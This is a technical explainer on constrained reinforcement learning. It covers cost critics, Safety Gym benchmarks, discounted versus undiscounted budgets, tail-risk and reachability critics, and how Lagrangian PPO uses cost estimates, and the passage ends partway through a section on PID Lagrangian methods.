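# Separate cost critics in constrained reinforcement learning as interpretable safety signals

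## Rewards, costs and budgets

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second signal, the cost, which marks behaviour the designer considers unsafe, and requires the agent to keep its total cost within a budget. Many algorithms for this problem train a neural network, called the cost critic, to predict the agent's future cost. These algorithms use the prediction to guide training, but it is also a running estimate of how much unsafe behaviour lies ahead, so a person overseeing the agent might hope to use it as a warning.

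### Policies, returns and critics

An agent interacts with its environment in steps. At each step it observes a state (for a robot, its sensor readings), takes an action (a motor command) and receives a reward, which is a single number. The policy, written π, is the rule that turns states into actions. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network that usually outputs probabilities over actions, so the same state can lead to different actions.

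An episode is a run from a starting state to an end point, and its return is the sum of the rewards along the way. Many algorithms instead use a discounted return, which multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

Three further quantities describe what a policy can expect from a given point onwards. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives them in the standard form:

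- The value function, V(s), is the expected discounted return when the agent starts in state s and follows its policy from there.
- The action-value function, Q(s, a), is the same expectation when the agent first takes action a and only then follows its policy.
- The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better action a is than the policy's average behaviour in that state.

If a state has a value of 10 and braking there has an action-value of 12, braking has an advantage of 2, and the agent should brake more often.

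Nobody can compute these quantities exactly outside small textbook problems, because that would mean averaging over every possible future. A critic is a neural network that approximates one of them from experience. Actor-critic training pairs the critic with the policy network, called the actor, and repeats three steps. The agent runs its current policy and records what happens. The training algorithm then moves the critic's predictions towards the returns that followed. Finally, it uses the critic to estimate advantages, and raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers it for those that turned out worse.

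A value depends on the policy being followed. The same stretch of road has a different value under a careful driver than under a reckless one, so each change to the actor also changes the value the critic should predict.

### The constrained problem

The standard formal model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Eitan Altman set out in his 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Its publisher, Routledge, describes the subject as a single controller with several objectives, such as delay, loss and throughput, where the designer optimises one objective subject to inequality constraints on the others. The first part of the book develops the theory for finite state spaces. Researchers in deep reinforcement learning now apply the framework to robots with continuous states and actions.

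A CMDP contains everything in an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem (states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward) and adds a cost function c and a budget d. The task is then:

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

J_r(π) is the expected total reward under policy π, and J_c(π) is the expected total cost. A problem can have several costs, each with its own budget. Every quantity defined for reward has a cost counterpart, obtained by replacing r with c in its definition. These include the cost value function, the cost action-value function and the cost advantage. The cost critic is the network that approximates the cost value or action-value function.

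The constraint applies to average cost, which matters when using it to judge safety. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) points out that a limit on expected cumulative cost is weaker than a requirement that every step be safe. Such a limit also differs from a chance constraint, which requires the agent to stay in safe states throughout with at least a stated probability. For example, if the budget is 25, a policy that incurs no cost in nine episodes out of ten and a cost of 250 in the tenth averages exactly 25 and satisfies the constraint.

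Three kinds of failure therefore need separate names. An unsafe event is a single step on which the agent incurs cost. An episode overrun is an episode whose total cost exceeds the budget. A constraint violation occurs when the policy's expected total cost exceeds the budget. The policy in the example has many unsafe events and an overrun in every tenth episode, but it does not violate the constraint.

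A paper's formal constraint can also differ from the one used in its experiments. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark paper, defines the constraint on discounted cost and requires it to hold from every state. In its experiments, a policy counts as safe if its undiscounted cost, averaged over 128 evaluation episodes, stays below the budget. This test is looser than the definition in one way, because an average over episodes can hide states from which the policy goes over budget. It is stricter in another, because cost is never negative and the undiscounted total is therefore at least as large as the discounted one.

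### Safety Gym and its successor

Most experiments on cost critics use one family of simulated robot tasks, which began with Safety Gym, released by OpenAI in November 2019. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) describes it in full. A robot has to complete a task in a cluttered arena without touching certain objects or entering certain areas. There are three robots: Point, which turns and moves on a flat plane; Car, which has two independently driven wheels; and Doggo, which walks on four legs. In the Goal task the robot moves to a series of target positions, in Button it presses whichever button is lit, and in Push it moves a box into a target area. The robot earns reward for completing the task, and a smaller bonus for progress towards it.

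The robot incurs cost from the clutter around it. Hazards are circles on the floor that the robot can cross but should not enter, vases are fragile blocks, pillars are fixed obstacles, and "gremlins" are moving objects that it must avoid. In the Button task, pressing the wrong button also incurs cost. The simulator rearranges the layout at the start of every episode, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a route. Each combination of robot and task has three levels. Level 0 has no constraints, and levels 1 and 2 have increasingly dense clutter. This gives 18 constrained environments and 9 unconstrained ones for debugging.

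By default, Safety Gym's cost signal is 1 on a step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise. Safety Gym can also report a separate cost for each kind of object, but Ray and colleagues combined these into one signal with one constraint for their experiments. They fixed every episode at 1,000 steps, summed cost over the episode without discounting, and set the budget at d = 25, which allows unsafe interactions on an average of 2.5% of steps.

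A cost of 25 in this setting is a count of steps, regardless of severity or cause. A robot that stays in one hazard for 25 steps uses the same budget as a robot that hits 25 vases for a step each. The designer also decides what counts as unsafe. In the level 1 Goal environments, the robot can hit a vase without incurring a cost, while at level 2 it has to avoid vases. Ray and colleagues leave the choice of budget in Safety Gym to the designer. They used 25 themselves, and Tomilin and colleagues still treat that value as the default in 2026.

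Safety Gym depended on mujoco-py, software whose updates and support stopped after 2021. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the suite to work directly with the physics simulator MuJoCo. It kept the three robots, fixed the excessive oscillation of Point and Car, and added a racing car and a four-legged "ant". It also added camera-based tasks, multi-agent tasks, tasks that run on graphics processors, and a library of 16 safe reinforcement-learning algorithms. The most relevant addition for cost critics is probably the velocity tasks, in which a walking or running robot earns reward for moving forward and incurs cost for moving too fast. Predicting cost in these tasks differs from predicting it in an arena of hazards, because speed is a property of the robot's own motion, while a hazard may be some distance away and matter only if the robot heads for it.

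Tomilin and colleagues call Safety-Gymnasium the most widely used benchmark for safe reinforcement learning with continuous control, and other papers from 2026 support this. *CSPO* (2026) tests on nine of its tasks and *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) on eight. *CORMA* (2026) uses its Point and Car robots on Goal, Button and Push, alongside tasks from Bullet-Safety-Gym. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) still uses modified tasks from the older Safety Gym. CRAX is meant to be a faster alternative, and on three shared tasks it ran at 25 to 180 times Safety-Gymnasium's peak simulation speed. Tomilin and colleagues also made most of the inherited tasks harder, so scores from the two suites are generally not comparable.

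### Why keep cost apart from reward

A designer could instead subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the agent does something unsafe. Ray and colleagues give two reasons against this.

The penalty is hard to choose. A designer usually knows what level of safety is needed, but the algorithm needs a weight that sets how much reward to subtract for each unsafe step. No formula converts the safety requirement into a weight, or shows before training whether a given weight will meet it. If the weight is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing useful.

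OpenAI's *Safety Gym* announcement (2019) illustrates the difficulty of choosing a penalty with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a trip pays 10 and a collision costs 50. If reckless driving adds six trips and one collision a day, it brings in an extra 60 and costs an extra 50, so the agent learns to drive recklessly. A fine of 70 would make reckless driving unprofitable. But a designer who wants at most one collision a year cannot work out the right fine from that limit alone, because it depends on how speed, trips and collisions trade off on these particular roads, which the designer learns only by training the agent. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer instead states the acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets it.

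Recent results from Tomilin and colleagues fit this argument, with some caveats. One method they tested, which subtracts cost from reward, ended training within the budget in 50% of their settings (eight tasks at three difficulty levels). PPO-Lagrangian, a standard method that adjusts the weight during training, did so in 96%. A suitable fixed weight may well exist for each task, and the comparison does not rule that out. The objection is only that nobody knows the weight in advance. PPO-Lagrangian also traded away reward for safety, so its rewards were low.

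The other reason is that even a weight that produces a safe policy in the end does not guarantee safe behaviour during training, which matters if the agent learns in the real world. Ray and colleagues write that stating safety as a constraint, and then exploring in a way that satisfies it, resolves both difficulties. This depends mostly on the exploration, because a constraint only specifies what should hold during training, and an algorithm still has to achieve it. They concede that standard methods that learn only from fresh experience must keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them. On one CRAX task, a humanoid robot with a speed limit, three of the four constrained methods that Tomilin and colleagues tracked went over budget during training, although all four finished within it. The argument about choosing a penalty therefore seems considerably stronger than the argument about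 training.

Ray and colleagues also conjecture that costs are easier to reuse across tasks than rewards. A cost for striking a human applies whatever the robot is building, while a reward for assembling one product has little bearing on assembling another. Someone still has to write or learn that cost correctly, and critics of the approach regard this as the same problem as specifying a reward correctly.

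Task and safety signals can be kept separate without a budget. Multi-objective reinforcement learning, for example, looks for good compromises among several separate signals without treating any one of them as satisfied. Ray and colleagues accept that their argument for separating task from safety applies equally well to that approach. They prefer constraints because they think safety requirements usually have a saturation point, beyond which reducing cost further no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. The budget marks that point, and the multi-objective formulation has no standard equivalent.

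This is plausible for an engineering tolerance, such as a permitted rate of minor scrapes. It is harder to accept for Safety Gym's budget of 25 unsafe steps per episode, since a robot with 10 is safer than one with 25, and nothing in the simulated world changes at 25. That budget is better understood as a decision about how much unsafe behaviour to tolerate in exchange for reward. It still gives an observer a fixed value to compare a prediction against.

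Ray and colleagues argue about how to specify safe behaviour and train for it. Reading the cost critic as a safety signal goes a step further, and is possible because cost is kept separate from reward. Discounting aside, the critic estimates how many unsafe steps are still to come, so its output is in the designer's own units and can be compared with a budget in those units. Whether anyone should rely on the estimate depends on whether it rises when violations lie ahead and stays low when they do not, and on whether the signal stays clear when the algorithm combines it with reward, as it must to update the policy.

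## What a cost critic estimates, and what it does not

The cost critic approximates the cost value function, the expected discounted cost still to come under the current policy. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, write it as:

V_C(s) = E[c_0 + γc_1 + γ²c_2 + …], starting from state s

Here c_t is the cost t steps from now, and E is the average over the policy's random choices and the environment's random responses. The cost action-value Q_C(s, a) and the cost advantage A_C(s, a) = Q_C(s, a) − V_C(s) are defined as they are for reward. Averaging V_C over the possible starting states gives J_C(π), the quantity that the constraint limits (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022, *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*). V_C, Q_C and A_C do not include cost that the agent has already incurred.

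### A corridor with one hazard

Suppose an agent starts in cell 1 of a five-cell corridor and moves one cell to the right at each step until it reaches cell 5. Cell 4 is a hazard, and the step into it has a cost of 1. The discount factor is 0.9.

The values are calculated backwards from cell 4, where the one remaining step has a cost of 0, so V_C is 0. In cell 3, the next step has a cost of 1 and no cost follows it, so V_C is 1. Cell 2 is one step further from that cost, so its V_C is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and cell 1's is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

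The estimate rises as the agent approaches the hazard and falls to 0 once the agent is inside, because the cost has already been incurred. A person watching only this number would see the warning disappear at the moment of the accident. Some papers assign the cost for being in an unsafe state instead of for entering it, which moves the peak one step later. An agent takes several steps to cross a Safety Gym hazard, so the estimate there should fall more gradually.

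### Learning the values from experience

The backwards calculation needs a map of the corridor. A critic learns the same numbers from recorded steps, using the relation behind the calculation: the value of a state is the cost of the next step plus the discounted value of the state after it. Temporal-difference learning moves the estimate part of the way towards that sum each time the agent takes a step:

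V_C(s) ← (1 − η)V_C(s) + η[c + γV_C(s′)]

Here s′ is the next state, η is the step size, and the sum in square brackets is the target. Gao and colleagues give the equivalent update for Q_C. A neural network cannot overwrite one entry at a time, so the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between its output and the target.

With all estimates starting at 0 and a step size of 0.5, three trips down the corridor give these values:

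| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After trip 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After trip 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| After trip 3 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| True value | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

The target contains the critic's own estimate for the next state, so news of the hazard travels back only one cell per trip. After two trips the critic still outputs 0 for cell 1, although every trip ends up in the hazard. (Trained critics can also sit below the true cost for other reasons, which have to do with how the policy uses them.)

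With longer targets, information about a cost reaches earlier states faster. *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues, 2026) defines its target over n steps. The algorithm adds up n observed costs, with discounting, then uses the critic's estimate for the costs after that. With n = 3, a single trip would give cell 1 a target of 0.81. But longer targets also vary more from one episode to the next, because they include more chance events. The paper's benchmark experiments used n = 1.

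Generalised advantage estimation blends all these lengths. It starts from the one-step error,

δ_t = c_t + γV_C(s_{t+1}) − V_C(s_t)

which is positive when a step turns out costlier than the critic predicted. The estimated cost advantage is then a fading sum of the errors that follow:

A_t = δ_t + (γw)δ_{t+1} + (γw)²δ_{t+2} + …

The weight w lies between 0 and 1. Papers usually call it λ, but it is unrelated to the Lagrange multiplier. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) sets the discount factor to 0.99 and w to 0.95 in the two algorithms that use this estimator.

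If the algorithm holds the critic fixed during trip 3 in the corridor, the estimates from after trip 2 produce errors of 0.2025, 0.45 and 0.25 at cells 1, 2 and 3. With w = 0, the estimated advantage at cell 1 is the first error alone, about 0.20. With w = 1 it is 0.81, which is the observed discounted cost minus the critic's estimate of 0. With w = 0.95 it is 0.77. Adding the critic's current estimate for the cell to the estimated advantage gives a training target for the critic.

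The true cost advantage at cell 1 is 0, because the agent has only one action there and that action's expected cost is therefore the average. The 0.77 is entirely an error of the half-trained critic. A large estimated cost advantage can therefore mean that an action is dangerous, or just that the critic is not yet fully trained.

### The same state under two policies

Suppose the agent in cell 3 can now either go straight ahead into the hazard or step around it at no cost. Going ahead has a Q_C of 1, and stepping around has a Q_C of 0. If the policy goes ahead with probability p, V_C for cell 3 is p. The same cell, beside the same hazard, therefore has a value of 0.01 under a careful policy that goes ahead 1% of the time and 0.9 under a careless one that does so 90% of the time.

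So a low reading beside a hazard means that this agent will probably stay out of it, but does not show whether another policy would. The cost advantage also changes with the policy, and is easy to misread. Going ahead has an advantage of 0.99 under the careful policy but only 0.1 under the careless one, because the careless policy usually goes ahead anyway. Q_C is a better guide than A_C to whether an action is dangerous, though in longer tasks Q_C also depends on how the policy behaves after the first action.

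A cost critic's estimates depend on the policy, which causes problems when the training data comes from many policies. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) describe this problem for their safety critic. If the data includes a random policy from the start of training, even a cautious action can look unsafe because reckless actions followed it. They wanted varied data that included failures, but with later behaviour that resembled a safe policy's. They therefore trained the critic on episodes in which it blocks any action it rates as too risky.

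*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) uses one policy for the task and a backup policy that takes over when there is danger. It trains the critic on the behaviour of the two together, since the task policy never acts alone. A low cost estimate may therefore partly reflect the backup policy, and would no longer hold without it.

Even switching from training to testing can change the policy. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, tested their trained agents with the randomness switched off, so each agent took its average action. A critic that learned from randomly sampled actions estimates costs for a slightly different policy from the one being tested. How much this matters probably varies by task, because near the edge of a hazard, a small random change in action can affect whether the agent incurs cost.

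### Discounted estimates and undiscounted budgets

The Safety Gym budget of 25 limits the undiscounted cost of a 1,000-step episode, while critics usually learn discounted cost. Tetteh and Fleming state that this is the case for the implementations they used. The difference is large. A robot that incurs cost at a steady average of 0.025 per step uses exactly 25 over the episode. At a discount factor of 0.99, the correct output for its critic is

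0.025 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.025 / 0.01 = 2.5

An observer who compared 2.5 with the budget of 25 would conclude that the robot was using a tenth of its budget, when it was using all of it. The robot would have to incur a steady cost of 0.25 per step, or 250 over the episode, for the critic to output 25.

The gap between the discounted value and the undiscounted total depends on when the cost falls, so multiplying by ten does not correct it. Suppose the robot will spend 25 consecutive steps in a hazard and incur no other cost. The discounted value is 22.2 if it enters the hazard now and 0.15 if it enters in 500 steps, but the undiscounted total is 25 in both cases.

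It makes more sense to read the output as a rate. Multiplying V_C by (1 − γ) gives a weighted average of the cost per step, in which nearer steps count for more. In the steady example this is 0.01 × 2.5 = 0.025, which can be compared with the budget per step, 25/1,000 = 0.025. Ray and colleagues use the same 0.025 as their benchmark for cost over a whole training run. At γ = 0.99, the next 100 steps carry about 63% of the weight, so the rate mostly describes the near future and is much better suited to warning of imminent danger than to forecasting the episode's total cost.

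The time limit also complicates the estimate because, unless the agent's observation includes the time step, the critic must give the same output for the same observation at step 10 and at step 990, when at most ten more steps can incur cost. Setting γ to 1 would remove the discounting gap, but the critic would then have to predict the total cost of hundreds of uncertain steps, and errors in its estimates for late states would carry back to earlier states without being discounted.

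### Unsafe events, overruns and violations

Researchers use the word "violation" for different failures. Thananjeyan and colleagues mean an unsafe event, such as hitting a wall, while Gao and colleagues define their formal constraint in terms of constraint violations. Gu and colleagues also list a constraint on the probability that an episode's total cost stays within its bound, where the failure is an episode that exceeds the bound.

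The cost critic provides the most direct information about constraint violation. Its average output over starting states estimates J_C(π), which can be compared with the budget. If the designer states the budget in discounted terms, the only error in this comparison is the critic's own. The critic provides less specific information about unsafe events. An output of 0.5 might mean a 50% chance of one contact on the next step or, at γ = 0.99, a certain contact about 69 steps away.

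Overruns are harder still, partly because the critic leaves out the cost the agent has already accumulated. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) handles this by estimating the expected cost of the whole episode as the discounted cost so far plus γ^t times the critic's value for the current state. Leaving discounting aside, suppose two robots are in the same place with the same policy, and the critic gives 3 for both. If one has already accumulated a cost of 24 and the other has accumulated none, their expected totals are 27, which is an overrun, and 3.

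Sauté RL adds the remaining budget to the state. This extra number starts at 1 and falls by c/d at each step, so it drops below 0 once the episode goes over budget. A critic and a policy that receive it can at least tell the two robots apart. Tetteh and Fleming tried four settings of this approach on dense navigation tasks, and none brought the worst tenth of episodes within budget.

The other reason is that an average hides the spread between episodes. Tetteh and Fleming measured this spread by running each trained policy for 100 new episodes and recording the mean cost and the average over the ten highest-cost episodes. On the level 1 Goal task with the Point robot, constrained policy optimization (CPO), which checks estimated cost at every policy update, had a mean cost of 19 over three training runs, within the budget of 25. Its ten highest-cost episodes averaged 139, more than five times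 the budget, so the other ninety averaged about 6. An accurate undiscounted cost critic, evaluated at the start of an episode and averaged over layouts, would have given 19.

The CPO agents also earned very little reward (2.9, against about 25 for three of the other four algorithms), so they were not competent agents with occasional lapses. Those three algorithms went over budget even on average, with mean costs of 47 to 52 overall and 110 to 134 in the worst tenth. Across all nine reported combinations of algorithm and task, the mean cost in the worst tenth was 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget.

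Two episodes with the same total cost can also differ in how that cost is spread over time. Eckel and colleagues compare two paths along the edge of a forbidden zone. Their cumulative costs are similar, but the longest unbroken stretch of unsafe steps is 8 on one path and 3 on the other. They argue that long stretches do more harm, and that brief crossings help the agent learn where the boundary lies. Their metric, expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), takes the longest unsafe stretch in each trajectory, divides it by the trajectory's length, keeps the largest result in each batch of experience, and averages over batches. EMCC records what happened during training and does not predict anything about a given state. But it can distinguish long unsafe stretches from brief ones when the total costs are equal, which even a perfectly accurate cost critic cannot do.

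### Other estimates that go by similar names

Papers use "safety critic" for several different quantities. Two hypothetical states show how much these quantities can differ. In state A, the robot is certain to touch an obstacle once, on the next step. In state B, it has a 2% chance of getting stuck against the obstacle for the next 50 steps and a 98% chance of no contact. Neither state leads to any other cost, and the figures below are undiscounted.

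| Estimate | Question it answers | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-step cost model | How much cost will the next step bring? | 1 | 0.02 |
| Cost critic | How much cost will this policy incur from here, on average? | 1 | 1 |
| Failure-probability critic | How likely is at least one unsafe event? | 1 | 0.02 |
| Tail-risk critic, worst 10% | How much cost comes in the worst tenth of futures? | 1 | 10 |
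| Tail-risk critic, worst 2% | How much cost comes in the worst fiftieth of futures? | 1 | 50 |
| Reachability value | Could the best possible control still avoid every unsafe state? | Depends on the controls | Depends on the controls |

Only state B can exceed a budget of 25, but without discounting, the cost critic's estimate is the same for both states. At γ = 0.99, fifty consecutive contacts have a discounted cost of 39.5. A 2% chance of that gives state B an expected cost of 0.79, which is the lower of the two estimates and makes state B look safer.

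**Per-step cost models** estimate E[c | s, a], the expected cost of the current step alone, which is what a cost critic with γ = 0 estimates. Ray and colleagues mention a related constraint, from Dalal and others, that limits this quantity separately in every state. A per-step model is the easiest of the five to learn because each recorded step includes the cost it has to predict, but it also gives the least advance warning. In the corridor without the detour, it outputs 0 in cells 1 and 2, and 1 only in cell 3.

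**Failure-probability critics.** Srinivasan and colleagues call their method safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning (SQRL). They wanted to avoid catastrophes such as a robot falling over or dropping an object, and they end the episode when one happens. Their critic satisfies

Q_safe(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ · E[Q_safe(s′, a′)]

where I(s) is 1 if the state is unsafe and 0 otherwise. The factor (1 − I(s)) stops the count at the first failure, so fifty contacts weigh no more than one. Thananjeyan and colleagues use the same recursion in Recovery RL, and point out that it equals the probability of a future failure when the discount factor is 1 and episodes end on failure. With γ below 1 the output is a discounted probability: at 0.99, a certain failure 100 steps away reads 0.37.

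A failure probability is easy to act on because it lies between 0 and 1. When an action's estimated risk exceeds a threshold, SQRL forbids the action and Recovery RL hands control to its second policy. But a failure probability is poorly suited to a budget of 25 unsafe steps. A robot that spreads those steps fairly evenly over its episodes will almost always have at least one contact ahead of it, so an undiscounted failure probability would stay close to 1 for most of the episode and give an observer little information.

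**Tail-risk critics.** These estimate the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst fraction α of possible futures. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, proposed worst-case soft actor-critic, which adds such a critic to a standard actor-critic algorithm and applies the constraint to the tail. The original version treats future cost as if it followed a bell curve with mean Q_C and standard deviation σ_C, which gives

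CVaR_α = Q_C + σ_C · φ(Φ⁻¹(α)) / α

Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. (*GIN* (2022), a paper on autonomous driving, restates the formula with Φ in place of Φ⁻¹.) For the worst 10%, the estimate is the mean plus about 1.75 standard deviations.

State B is a hard test for this formula because its cost is either 0 or 50, which is far from a bell curve. With a standard deviation of 7, the formula overestimates the cost in the worst 10% of cases (13.3, against a true value of 10) and greatly underestimates it in the worst 2% (17.9, against a true value of 50).

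A quantile critic does not assume a shape for the cost distribution. The critic that Ovinnikov and colleagues trained for a four-legged robot outputs 32 evenly spaced quantiles of discounted future cost. The average of all 32 gives an ordinary cost estimate, and the average of the top two gives a tail estimate. Comparing the two is probably most useful to an observer, since a wide gap between them marks a state like B. But the number of quantiles limits how rare an event the critic can register. The highest of the 32 is at the 98.4% level, so even with perfectly learned quantiles, a disaster with a probability below 1 in 64 would affect neither average.

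The choice of α matters too. In state B, the worst-10% estimate is 10, below a budget of 25, and the estimate reaches the budget only when α is 4% or less. A tail-risk critic still measures discounted cost from the current state onwards. Tetteh and Fleming caution that this is not interchangeable with the tail of whole-episode totals that they measure.

**Reachability values.** These come from control theory, where an engineer describes safety by a margin g(s), such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, which is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. Leaving out disturbances, the value of a state is

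V(s) = max over controls of [min over time of g(s_t)]

This value is the smallest safety margin the agent will have at any point if it acts as well as possible from now on. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the fuller version, which also assumes the worst possible disturbances. A positive value means the agent can still stay safe, and a negative one means failure is already unavoidable.

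Learning this value by repeated updates runs into a technical problem, because the undiscounted recursion does not reliably pull estimates towards a single answer. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, introduced a discounted form that does:

V(s) = (1 − γ)g(s) + γ min{g(s), max_a V(s′)}

As γ approaches 1, the solution approaches the original value. In the corridor with a detour, cell 3 has a positive value whether the agent is careful or careless, because it is possible to step around the hazard. A reachability value therefore depends on the situation alone, while a cost critic's estimate also depends on the agent's policy. This makes the reachability value better for judging whether there is still time to intervene, provided that whoever intervenes can act as well as the formula assumes. It can't be used with a cost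 budget, though, because it measures only how bad the worst moment is, not how long it lasts.

Some versions do not assume the best possible control. *λ-Reachability* (2026) defines the value for a fixed policy and reverses the sign, so that high numbers mean danger. One critic that Tetteh and Fleming tested works similarly. Its target is the larger of the current 0-or-1 violation signal and the discounted value of the next state. In the original corridor it would learn 0.81, 0.9 and 1, the same values as the cost critic. But for fifty certain contacts in a row it would give 1, where an undiscounted cost critic gives 50.

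*Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) compares a reachability value with an SQRL-style critic on a simple simulated system whose true safe states are known. The SQRL-style critic found most of the safe states, but its classifications depended heavily on the threshold chosen to separate safe from unsafe. The reachability value has a threshold of 0 by definition. A high SQRL value means danger, so the paper plots 1 minus that value to match the reachability value, which is high for safe states.

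## How Lagrangian PPO and constrained policy optimization use the cost critic

Lagrangian PPO and constrained policy optimization (CPO) both use the cost critic to judge which actions bring more cost than usual. To keep the policy within the budget, Lagrangian PPO measures the cost of recent episodes and adjusts a penalty until the measured cost comes down to the budget. CPO uses the critic to predict the next policy's cost and looks for an update whose predicted cost is within the budget, so a critic with the wrong scale does more harm in CPO than in Lagrangian PPO.

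### One iteration of Lagrangian PPO

Lagrangian methods replace the constrained problem with an unconstrained one:

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

The Lagrange multiplier λ is the amount of reward subtracted for each unit of cost. When the policy is over budget, raising λ makes the expression smaller, so the minimisation raises λ. When the policy is under budget, the minimisation lowers λ, which reaches 0 if the policy stays under budget.

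Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a standard actor-critic algorithm that limits how much the policy can gain from changing in a single update. Lagrangian PPO adds a cost critic and λ to it. One iteration has six steps:

1. The agent runs its current policy and records the reward and cost of every step. Ray and colleagues used batches of 30,000 steps for the Point and Car robots, which is 30 episodes.
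2. The algorithm fits the reward critic to the observed rewards and the cost critic to the observed costs.
3. It computes a reward advantage A_r and a cost advantage A_c for every recorded action, usually with generalised advantage estimation.
4. It combines the two into a single number, A = (A_r − λA_c)/(1 + λ).
5. It changes the policy so that actions with a positive A become more likely and actions with a negative A become less likely.
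6. It compares the average total cost of the recorded episodes with the budget, and raises or lowers λ.

The order of the updates varies between implementations. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for an open-source library of safe reinforcement-learning algorithms, gives two orders. Its explanation puts the λ update after the policy step, while its list of function calls puts the λ update before the policy step and fits the critics last. In the second order, the advantages come from critics fitted to earlier batches, so the cost critic lags slightly behind the policy it evaluates.

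Suppose that cutting across a hazard has a reward advantage of 0.5 and a cost advantage of 1. If the critics' outputs stay the same, the combined advantage depends only on λ. At λ = 0 it is 0.5, and the agent learns to cut across more often. At λ = 0.5 it is 0. At λ = 1 it is (0.5 − 1)/2 = −0.25, and the agent learns to go around.

Dividing by 1 + λ makes the absolute values of the reward and cost weights add up to 1. At λ = 9, for example, these values are 0.1 for the reward advantage and 0.9 for the cost advantage. Without the division, a large λ would also make the combined advantages and the policy updates large.

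The policy step uses the ratio ρ between an action's probability under the new policy and its probability under the old one. PPO maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where clip holds ρ between its two limits. With the common setting ε = 0.2, making a good action more than 20% likelier brings no further gain, and neither does making a bad action more than 20% less likely. The algorithm makes several passes over the same batch, and clipping removes the incentive to move far from the policy that collected the data.

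The two critics remain separate networks throughout, and their estimates meet only in step 4. (Some algorithms train a single mixed critic instead.)

### Setting λ from measured cost

The usual rule for λ is

λ ← max(λ + η(J_c − d), 0)

where η is a learning rate and J_c is the average total cost of the episodes that the agent has just run. SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of another open-source library, gives an example with a starting λ of 0.001, a learning rate of 0.035, a budget of 25 and a measured episode cost of 50. The rule gives

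0.001 + 0.035 × (50 − 25) = 0.876

SafePO's code instead passes the excess of 25 to Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step by the typical size of recent gradients. Adam's first step is about as large as the learning rate, whatever the excess, so λ rises only to about 0.036. If episode cost stayed at 50, λ would need about 25 updates to reach 0.876. The same learning rate can therefore raise the penalty suddenly or gradually, depending on the optimiser.

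Standard on-policy code, including SafePO's and OmniSafe's, sets λ from recorded episode costs and doesn't use the cost critic, although some off-policy methods use the critic's estimate instead. Using recorded costs protects Lagrangian PPO from two kinds of critic error.

One kind of error is a constant offset in the cost critic's output. If the output is 5 too low in every state and γ = 0.99, the one-step error c + γV_C(s′) − V_C(s) is 0.05 too high for every action, so the ranking of actions by estimated cost does not change.

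The other error is in scale. If every cost advantage is half its true size, the penalty λA_c is too weak at first. Measured cost stays above the budget for longer, so λ keeps rising and should settle at about twice the value it would otherwise have had. The agent can end up within budget in both cases, so meeting the budget under Lagrangian PPO is weak evidence that the cost critic's estimates are right. Errors that change the ranking of actions are more serious, because no value of λ can correct them.

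### Oscillation and PID control

λ rises for as long as measured cost exceeds the budget, so it is at its highest just when cost comes back down to the budget. Suppose λ starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.035 and successive batches cost 50, 45, 40, 35, 30 and 25. The excesses add up to 75, and λ reaches 2.625. If a λ of 1.5 would have been enough to hold the policy at 25, the agent now faces a penalty that is too high and becomes more cautious than it needs to be. λ comes down only while cost is below the budget. By the time it has fallen far enough, the agent may be taking risks again, and the cycle repeats.

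Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain this with control theory. The usual λ update is integral control, which responds to the accumulated error. Engineers commonly damp the resulting oscillation by adding two terms, a proportional one for the current error and a derivative one for its rate of change. The combination is PID control. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the PID rule as

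λ = max(K_P · ξ + K_I · I + K_D · ∂, 0)

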